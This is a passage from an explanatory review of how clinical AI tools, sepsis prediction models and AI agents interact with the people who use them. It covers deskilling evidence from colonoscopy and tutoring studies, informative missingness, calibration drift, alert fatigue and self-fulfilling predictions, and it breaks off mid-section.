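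This comparison is between studies that differed in many ways, and none of them varied feedback experimentally. The 0.30 estimate is based on 24 results, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to use one-session experiments to predict how people will behave after a year. Hospitals may not resemble the studies with feedback, because a doctor who sends a patient to intensive care never finds out how the patient would have done on the ward.

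### Trust and the track record

Even with perfect feedback, trust falls slowly after a long good record. Suppose a doctor has seen 100 recommendations, 96 of them correct, and judges the system by its average accuracy. The system then breaks and is right only half the time. Ten cases after the failure, the average is 101 out of 110, or 92%. Fifty cases after the failure, it is still 81%. She would notice much sooner if she counted only the last 20 cases, but then a short run of bad luck could make her distrust a good system.

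People's feelings about a system seem to depend heavily on the latest case. In *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations* (Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues, 2026), 101 people worked through everyday problems, such as which shoes to wear for a day in Rome, with four simulated decision support systems. Each system handled ten problems. Two systems produced good outcomes on six of the ten, and the other two on four. Agreement with the participant's choice varied separately, with two systems agreeing on six problems and two on four.

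Participants rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100 after every decision. A good outcome raised satisfaction by 42.5 points, and agreement between the system and the participant raised it by 20.5. The system's overall performance made a difference of only 1.9 points, though the gap between six and four good outcomes in ten is small and easy to miss. Overall performance mattered more when the system disagreed with the participant and the outcome was good. Satisfaction was then 8 points higher if the system usually did well. Disagreement lowered satisfaction by about 4 points more when the system usually agreed with the participant.

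That last result is a problem for designers because advice can improve a decision only when it differs from what the person would have done. If a system rarely contradicts its users, they may be less satisfied with it on the few occasions when it is most useful. But Musicò and colleagues measured satisfaction, not reliance, the stakes were low, and the simulation, not the participant, determined whose choice took effect. It is not yet known whether a less satisfied doctor would also follow fewer recommendations.

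### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021, in a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The paper covered 1,443 such examinations by 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection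 rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a new tool from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In this case, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that heavier workloads could have lowered the detection rate. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel might have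 helped to test this, but Budzyń and colleagues had none. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, since the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop.

Comparison centres that never got AI would have helped show how much of the six-point fall in detection rate was due to AI. If their rate had fallen by four points over the same months, AI could account for only two of the six. The random switching in the second period doesn't settle this, because by then every endoscopist had worked with AI. The rate in that period was higher on days with AI (25.3%) than on days without it (22.4%), but both figures are below the original 28.4%. If working with AI lowered the doctors' unaided detection rate, other trials that use the same doctors for both groups may overstate what AI adds.

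The study's design also makes it impossible to distinguish a lost skill from a changed habit. Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the endoscopists had reallocated their attention, for instance from watching every frame to exposing more of the bowel wall. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle them. As of October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* still counted the study as the only direct evidence of deskilling in clinical work.

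### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Among the six experienced doctors, it changed little across the three phases (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%). After adjustment, neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor kept any gain from AI.

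The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The odds ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish study and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced Norwegians, so a modest loss would fit either result. The Norwegian study also compared results before and after, but over a longer period, so trainees' ordinary progress could have hidden some decline.

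*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. But the total may hide a shift in what doctors found. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the study's breakdown by type of growth, doctors without AI found more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate of doctors with AI. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. The researchers matched patients rather than randomising them, so the rooms may have differed in other ways.

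### Answers and hints

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of AI assistance in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems. Some of them had a chatbot that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

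Some of that gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but not those who got their answers from the chatbot. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest, and the gap shrank to 71% versus 77%. The gap remained statistically significant, but the difference in skipping did not.

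The way people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The three groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose their own approach, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. The answer-seekers missed out on practice, and perhaps lacked some willingness to struggle, but they can't have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour.

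Randomised trials with students have found similar effects. Liu and colleagues cite one by Bastani and colleagues, in which practising maths with the language model GPT-4 made high school students do worse when they later worked without it, though a version designed as a tutor did less harm. Another, by Barcaui, found a lasting decline in undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework.

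### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask the user to approve some of them. The user has to supervise the agent while getting a job done. The agent produces more plans, logs and text than anyone can read, and after enough requests people approve without looking closely. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

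Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This is a good reason to think that supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't establish that people get worse at it over time. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on users' own reports and on studies of other kinds of AI.

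The evidence from those other kinds is mixed. The Polish study and the fraction experiments support them, while the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no lasting loss. Some evidence also suggests that people can learn from a system. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of doctors who had trained with AI, although the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

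The evidence suggests that people lose skill when a system does the part of the work they would otherwise practise and they rarely find out whether it was right. The claim that using AI erodes skill in general is too broad. An endoscopist who sees a box on the screen still has to look at the tissue and decide, and a laboratory later examines what she removes. Someone who approves many requests from an agent has often done none of the work and may not learn about an error for weeks, if ever. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for agents than for ward alerts, even though the direct evidence on agents is more limited.

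### How lost skill closes the loop

Losing skill can lead people to rely more on a system, which erodes their skill further. Suppose a doctor and a system both typically miss a patient's risk by 10 points, with unrelated errors. The best weight on the system's advice is then 0.5, and her final estimates miss by about 7 points. If lack of practice doubles her own typical miss to 20 points, the best weight rises to 0.8, so she has good reason to defer more and gets even less practice. Her final estimates then miss by about 9 points, a change she could easily overlook. She will notice her loss of skill when the system is down and she is off by 20 points instead of 10.

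A user's loss of skill also affects what the system's developer can learn from her. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. At first she overrides 60 of the wrong ones, along with 45 that were right. A year later her judgement is weaker, and she overrides only 30 of the wrong ones.

| | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 | 30 |
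| Right recommendations overridden | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 70 |
| Agreement with the system | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 57% | 40% |

When doctors start accepting a model's recommendations without forming their own view, agreement rises even though the model has not changed. A developer who takes agreement as a sign of quality will conclude that the system has improved. Overrides also become a poorer guide to the model's mistakes, which matters if the developer uses them for retraining. A justified override usually draws on something the model lacked, such as how the patient looked, whereas an unexamined approval only repeats the model's output. Mitchell and colleagues expect agents trained on such approvals to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even more careless. They describe this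 feedback loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet measured it from end to end.

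## How operators' records and tests change the next output

In the ward example, the pneumonia patient's score rose because a nurse entered new measurements. The model had not been retrained. A doctor's orders can also raise a score. Suppose a man arrives in hospital with a fever and confusion. The doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. She puts the chance at 20%, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics before the result is back. If the model treats the antibiotics in his record as a sign of risk, its score rises at the next calculation and an alert appears, although the patient's condition has not changed.

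Whether a sepsis alert should make a clinician more confident in the diagnosis depends on what triggered it. Suppose she puts the chance of sepsis at 20%. If the alert appears for 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without, it multiplies the odds of sepsis by six, and her estimate should rise to 60%. But if it appears for everyone she starts on antibiotics, with or without sepsis, it adds nothing to what she knew, and her estimate should stay at 20%. The alert looks the same on the screen in both cases. If she continues an antibiotic she would have stopped without the alert, the drug stays on the record and helps keep the score up.

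### The Epic Sepsis Model

Something like this seems to have happened with Epic's widely used sepsis model. Epic's health record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to a company figure in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The first version of the sepsis model was a regression formula whose inputs included antibiotics, and it produced a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

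Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that version on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They wanted to know how well it worked before staff suspected sepsis. Suspicion isn't recorded, so they used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen) as a sign of it. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

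| Scores included | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The AUC of 0.87 includes scores from after patients had developed sepsis, so it doesn't show how well the model gives early warning. The AUC of 0.62 is more relevant, but in 85% of sepsis cases staff had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria. Without the scores that followed those orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Blood cultures seem to have mattered most. The AUC was 0.53 using only scores from before a culture order, and 0.61 using only scores from before an order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes,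 perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, which probably explains part of the drop in Epic's AUC. Sepsis patients typically had 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the earlier cut-off, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop shows how much harder it is to predict earlier, that difficulty accounts for about 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop, and Epic's reliance on what staff had ordered accounts for the other 0.06.

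The method may also explain why the result, 0.47, was slightly worse than chance. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas a typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and may have had many more chances to get a high score. Whatever the reason, a doctor at that hospital would have had little useful warning before she suspected sepsis herself.

### Epic's reply and results from clinical use

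Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use. It cited findings that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower, and that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner with no increase in antibiotic use.

The 44% figure matches a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study prone to bias. Cull's study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis may find more mild cases. For example, if 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die, and closer checking adds 60 milder cases, two of them fatal, mortality falls from 20% to 14% even if treatment has not improved.

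The evidence on antibiotics is stronger but mixed. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports faster treatment in a randomised study of emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement. Faster treatment is compatible with an AUC of 0.47, because an alert can prompt someone to give antibiotics sooner even if clinicians already suspect sepsis. In 47% of the Michigan sepsis cases, the first sign of that suspicion was an order for a lactate test.

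*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports much larger benefits, though without random assignment. It compared 86,884 hospital encounters from before clinicians could see the scores with 14,254 from the four months afterwards. The researchers trained models on the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. Mortality was 1.21% (expected 1.82%), and antibiotic use was 43.5% (expected 47.0%).

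The mortality result amounts to a third fewer deaths among all inpatients, which is almost too large to believe. Kamran and colleagues say that sepsis contributes to about a third of American hospital deaths, so if the two hospital populations are at all similar, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. Something else probably changed as well, but the study had no comparison hospital to show what. The expected figures also came from models trained on older records, which could misjudge the new patients' risk if staff had begun to test or document differently by the later period.

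### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can tune to their own data. It is far better at predicting sepsis before doctors act. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. The 0.47 therefore doesn't describe the current version, although Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

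The alerts were live during this test, which could have inflated the results. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, along with signs of organ failure. An alert that prompts a doctor to order the culture and the drugs can therefore help create the case it predicted. They acknowledge this and point out that sepsis rates stayed level after the switch, and that the hospitals already had alerts from the first version. This is fairly reassuring, though the rate could stay level even if the alerts changed which patients counted as cases.

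Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. Across 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, the AUC was 0.89 by a similar definition. Excluding scores generated after an order for cultures or antibiotics did not lower it, but excluding scores generated after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. Some of that drop may come from a change in the mix of patients, since a second measure, which tends to be higher where sepsis is more common, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time. Even so, the lactate result is a reason to doubt that the new version is fully independent of doctors' suspicions.

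### Informative missingness

A test order can predict an outcome even if the model never sees the result. Statisticians call this informative missingness, meaning that whether a value is present is itself related to the outcome. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, patients with an order had different odds of surviving three years than patients without one, whatever the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where they compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

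Hospitals collect routine samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains. A sample taken at another hour often means that someone was worried. Sicker patients also have more tests. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that surgical patients whom anaesthetists had classed as high-risk had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthiest patients.

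In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The model used patients' demographics, some admission details and the list of charges from the first day, which reflects what staff did, but no test results or vital signs. It predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records from two hospitals. The comparison is rough because the patients were different, but it suggests that a high AUC is weak evidence that a model has found anything the staff did not already suspect.

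Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. She orders a test because she fears a serious condition. The normal result reassures her, but the score stays high because she ordered the test. If she investigates why, her new orders may raise the score further.

A score that reflects staff's suspicions can still be useful to other people. A night doctor who has never met the patient may benefit from a sign that a colleague was worried. The colleague herself should give the score little weight, because it reflects her own suspicion.

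The larger difficulty is that what an order indicates about a patient can change. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 100 deteriorate, along with 9 of the other 900. A model can learn that a lactate order means a 20% risk. The hospital then adds lactate to its standard admission tests. Now all 1,000 patients have an order and the model predicts 200 cases, but there are still only 29. This is plausible, since 38% of the lactate orders in Kamran and colleagues' sepsis cases came from a ready-made set of orders rather than an individual request.

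### Four models that nobody changed

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) looked for this kind of drift in four systems at one large healthcare organisation. System A predicted deterioration on the wards, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D estimated risk from scans. Kopanitsa followed each system for 18 to 24 months and compared the results with those from before deployment. Nobody altered the models, their inputs or their thresholds during the follow-up.

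| System | AUC: before, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The calibration slope shows whether predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 means they are, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71, if the model predicts that one patient's odds are ten times another's, the actual ratio is about five (10^0.71 ≈ 5.1).

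In systems A and B, the slope fell clearly within six months while the AUC barely moved, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. System D doesn't fit this pattern well because its AUC also fell early, although Kopanitsa describes the order of events as general. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in Epic's second version over less than six months, but their weekly checks measured only how well it ranked and detected cases, not its calibration.

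Kopanitsa also found that in system A, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The fall was 0.35 for late data and 0.05 for changes in patients' demographics, though the latter could be chance. Missing inputs were clearly associated with the slope in all four systems, while demographic changes were not clearly associated with it in any. In systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not finished. A model that has learned to associate a missing lactate result with lower risk will give too low a score to a patient whose sample is still in the laboratory.

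These are only associations, and each system supplied at most about 24 monthly observations. Two quantities that both drift steadily will correlate even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis adjusted for time and checked whether the data problems came first, which strengthens the case for a causal link but doesn't prove it. Calibration could also have worsened because staff acted on the scores and prevented some of the predicted outcomes. The study has a single author, covers one organisation and keeps the systems anonymous, so the size of the drift may differ elsewhere.

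### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after many false ones. The number of false alerts depends heavily on how they are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations. When they counted each hospitalisation once, they found six false alerts for every true one and an AUC of 0.86. When they judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one and an AUC of 0.62.

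The second count is closer to what a doctor on the ward would experience. If she spent five minutes on each alert, she would need about two hours to find one case. She could reasonably start dismissing alerts after a glance, but then she might dismiss the true one too.

Hospitals can respond by raising the threshold, but this helps only up to a point. At a threshold of 9, Dutta and colleagues' version caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, and about one flag in nine was correct. Even at much higher thresholds, which few patients reached, no more than half of the flags were correct. A threshold can also go out of date. If calibration drifts as it did in Kopanitsa's systems, the same threshold will produce a different number of alerts a year later.

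Another response, which Wong and colleagues recommend, is to mute alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and muting then suppresses the later, correct alert.

Tired staff might also change what they record. A nurse might recheck a borderline breathing rate before entering it, or enter a whole round of measurements at the end instead of at each bedside. The model would then get its inputs later, which could make its alerts less accurate and the fatigue worse. There is little evidence for this last step. No doctor saw the alerts that Tuttle and colleagues counted. Two of Kopanitsa's systems logged whether staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, but neither showed a clear link between those responses and calibration.

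## How acting on a prediction changes its outcome

Ordering a test changes a model's inputs, but treating a patient can change the outcome that the model predicted, as when the right antibiotic keeps the man with pneumonia out of intensive care. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, call this form of performative prediction outcome performativity. The probability of an outcome then depends on both the person's features, x, and the prediction, ŷ:

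probability of outcome = p(x, ŷ)

A lender's prediction can affect whether a borrower defaults. If a bank charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it predicts are risky, the higher rate makes them more likely to default. Weather forecasts don't have this effect, because a forecast of rain doesn't affect the clouds.

Acting on a prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely (a self-fulfilling prediction) or less likely (a self-negating one). *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) gives the example of a navigation app that labels a road as quiet, which leads drivers to choose the road and fill it up. In hospitals, a self-negating prediction is often the aim, since a deterioration alert is meant to help staff prevent the deterioration.

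### Why a successful alert looks wrong

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients and correctly predicts that each has a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra treatment. Staff act on 75% of the alerts, and treatment halves the risk.

| | Patients | Risk | Number who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff act on the alert | 750 | 20% | 150 |
| Staff do not act | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |

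The model predicted 400 cases, but the alerts prevented 150 of them and the hospital saw only 250. Anyone who checks the model's calibration will therefore find that it appears to overpredict badly. A better treatment would make the model look even worse. If treatment removed the risk altogether for the patients who received it, only 10% of the flagged patients would deteriorate.

Acting on the alert also lowers the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk. Suppose the hospital has another 9,000 patients without an alert, 5% of whom deteriorate. The AUC is 0.70 if nobody acts on the alert and 0.64 if staff respond as above, because their response brings the flagged patients' rate of deterioration closer to that of the others.

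In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Doctors may then lose trust in the model and stop using it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often staff follow the recommendations, because if staff usually follow them, poor apparent accuracy could be a sign of success. It could also mean that staff are following a bad model, so this record is useful only alongside evidence that the treatment works.

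### Retraining on treated patients

Suppose the developer retrains the model on these 1,000 patients. The retrained model predicts a 25% risk for similar patients, which is accurate while the alerts are on. But the hospital sends an alert only when the predicted risk is at least 30%, so the alerts stop. Without them, the risk returns to 40%, and the next retraining starts the alerts again.

| Round | Predicted risk | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate, out of 1,000 |
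|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | On | 250 |
| 2 | 25% | Off | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | On | 250 |
| 4 | 25% | Off | 400 |

From the second round on, every prediction exactly matches the data it came from but is off by 15 percentage points for the patients it is used on. Better statistics would not help, because no prediction for this group can come true. A prediction of 30% or more triggers alerts, which lead to a rate of 25%, and a prediction below 30% triggers no alerts, which leads to a rate of 40%. If the alert threshold had been 20% instead of 30%, the alerts would have continued after the first retraining and the prediction of 25% would have remained correct.

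*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines a risk score that developers repeatedly replace with a new one fitted to the latest data, while staff intervene more strongly for patients with higher scores. Even if every new score fits its data perfectly, the predictions either settle at a value that accounts for their own effect or end up alternating between two values, depending on how strongly the interventions change the risk. Even when the predictions settle, using them to allocate limited treatment may not prevent the most harm to patients.

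Retraining a risk score after staff have acted on it introduces an error, because it pairs inputs from before they acted with outcomes from after. Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises the risk of an emergency admission. The first score reflects this risk, and doctors take high-risk patients off the drug. A new score fitted to the original prescriptions and the later admissions then underestimates how dangerous the drug is. If the new score replaces the first, doctors have less reason to stop the drug.

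A developer might try to avoid this by separating treated and untreated patients. In the worked example, the 250 untreated patients still show the original 40% risk only if staff ignored alerts at random. In practice, staff are more likely to ignore an alert about a patient who looks well, so the untreated patients' risk would probably be below 40%. Getting an accurate figure requires a method such as withholding some alerts at random or estimating the treatment's causal effect.

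A score called SPARRA estimates the risk of an emergency admission in the next 12 months for almost everyone in Scotland, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) presents the fourth version, developed from the records of about 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018. Doctors could already see version 3 scores during those years. If they gave extra care to patients with high scores and it prevented admissions, version 4 would underestimate the risk those patients would face without that care.

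The team proposes showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly worsens AUC and calibration. In the worked example, this would keep the prediction at 40% and the alerts on. It would also keep them on if the risk had fallen for an unrelated reason, such as a new vaccine, so it errs toward too much care. Liley and colleagues describe the distortion from version 3 as potential rather than measured.

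### Denying treatment to patients expected to die

Self-fulfilling predictions are most dangerous when doctors reserve a treatment for the patients most likely to survive. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical example involving extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

ECMO uses a lot of staff and equipment and can cause serious complications, so a hospital decides not to offer it to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, doctors therefore deny such patients ECMO, and the patients die. The developers then retrain the model on data from those years, and it predicts a 0% chance for such patients.

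Here retraining never reverses the decision, because it lowers a prediction that was already below the threshold. Even if 4% of the excluded patients survived without ECMO, the new model would predict 4% and the hospital would still exclude patients like them. The hospital also wouldn't find out if better machines could now save 30% of these patients, because none of them would have been on a machine.

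The rule also equates a patient's chance of survival with the benefit of treatment. Suppose one patient has a 9% chance of survival with ECMO and none without it, while another has a 90% chance with it and 88% without. ECMO raises the first patient's chance by nine percentage points and the second's by two, but the second patient gets it under the rule. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that treatment can be futile for some patients at high risk of death, such as those with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, but not for others.

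### Evidence from coma patients

Doctors can make self-fulfilling predictions without software. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a man who remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect severe brain damage and, after discussion with his family, withdraw life support. The decision may well be reasonable, but it prevents anyone from finding out if the prognosis was wrong.

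Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often patients who died after a cardiac arrest might have recovered. They studied 2,391 people who were unresponsive after resuscitation and were treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. For 1,431 of them, it was uncertain what continued treatment would have achieved. Most of these patients died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, in some cases perhaps after doctors had limited their treatment. Three or four experts reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

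In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, but all of them did so in only 227 (16%). At a threshold of 10%, at least one expert did so in 203 cases and all of them in 18. The 64% therefore reflects disagreement between experts more than missed recoveries. The experts' estimates could also be too low, because they knew that the patients had died and had learned from data in which patients with poor prognoses often lose life support. The study shows that a death in these records is often weak evidence that recovery was impossible, but it can't show how many patients would have recovered.

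A model trained on coma patients' records may learn to predict doctors' decisions to withdraw life support. To avoid copying mistaken withdrawals, *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings* trained its recovery model only on patients who had lived. Elmer and colleagues note that, in general, excluding patients who died after withdrawal may leave a group that isn't representative. A doctor who uses the model on a new patient also doesn't know whether that patient will live.

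### When harm raises the AUC

A prediction model can harm patients and score better on accuracy because of that harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this happens in a simplified setting. A single yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

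A model is called harmful if one of the groups has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one. It is called self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. This technical sense of "self-fulfilling" concerns only how well the model ranks patients, so a self-fulfilling model can still be good for them.

The paper's main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. In it, a medical centre that treats everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and decides to treat only the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who were benefiting and is still treating those who were not.

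The paper gives no patient numbers for this example, so suppose there are 100 patients in each group. Radiotherapy does not help patients with slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
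| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the better prognosis, and the share of those who died who had the worse one. Under the old policy, both are 60 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, which average 0.71. The model's predictions therefore distinguish survivors from those who died better under the new policy, even though twenty more people died within six months.

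The AUC rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. Only one group's treatment has changed, so a wider gap means either that the group with the better prognosis has improved or that the group with the worse prognosis has deteriorated. Which of these happened depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

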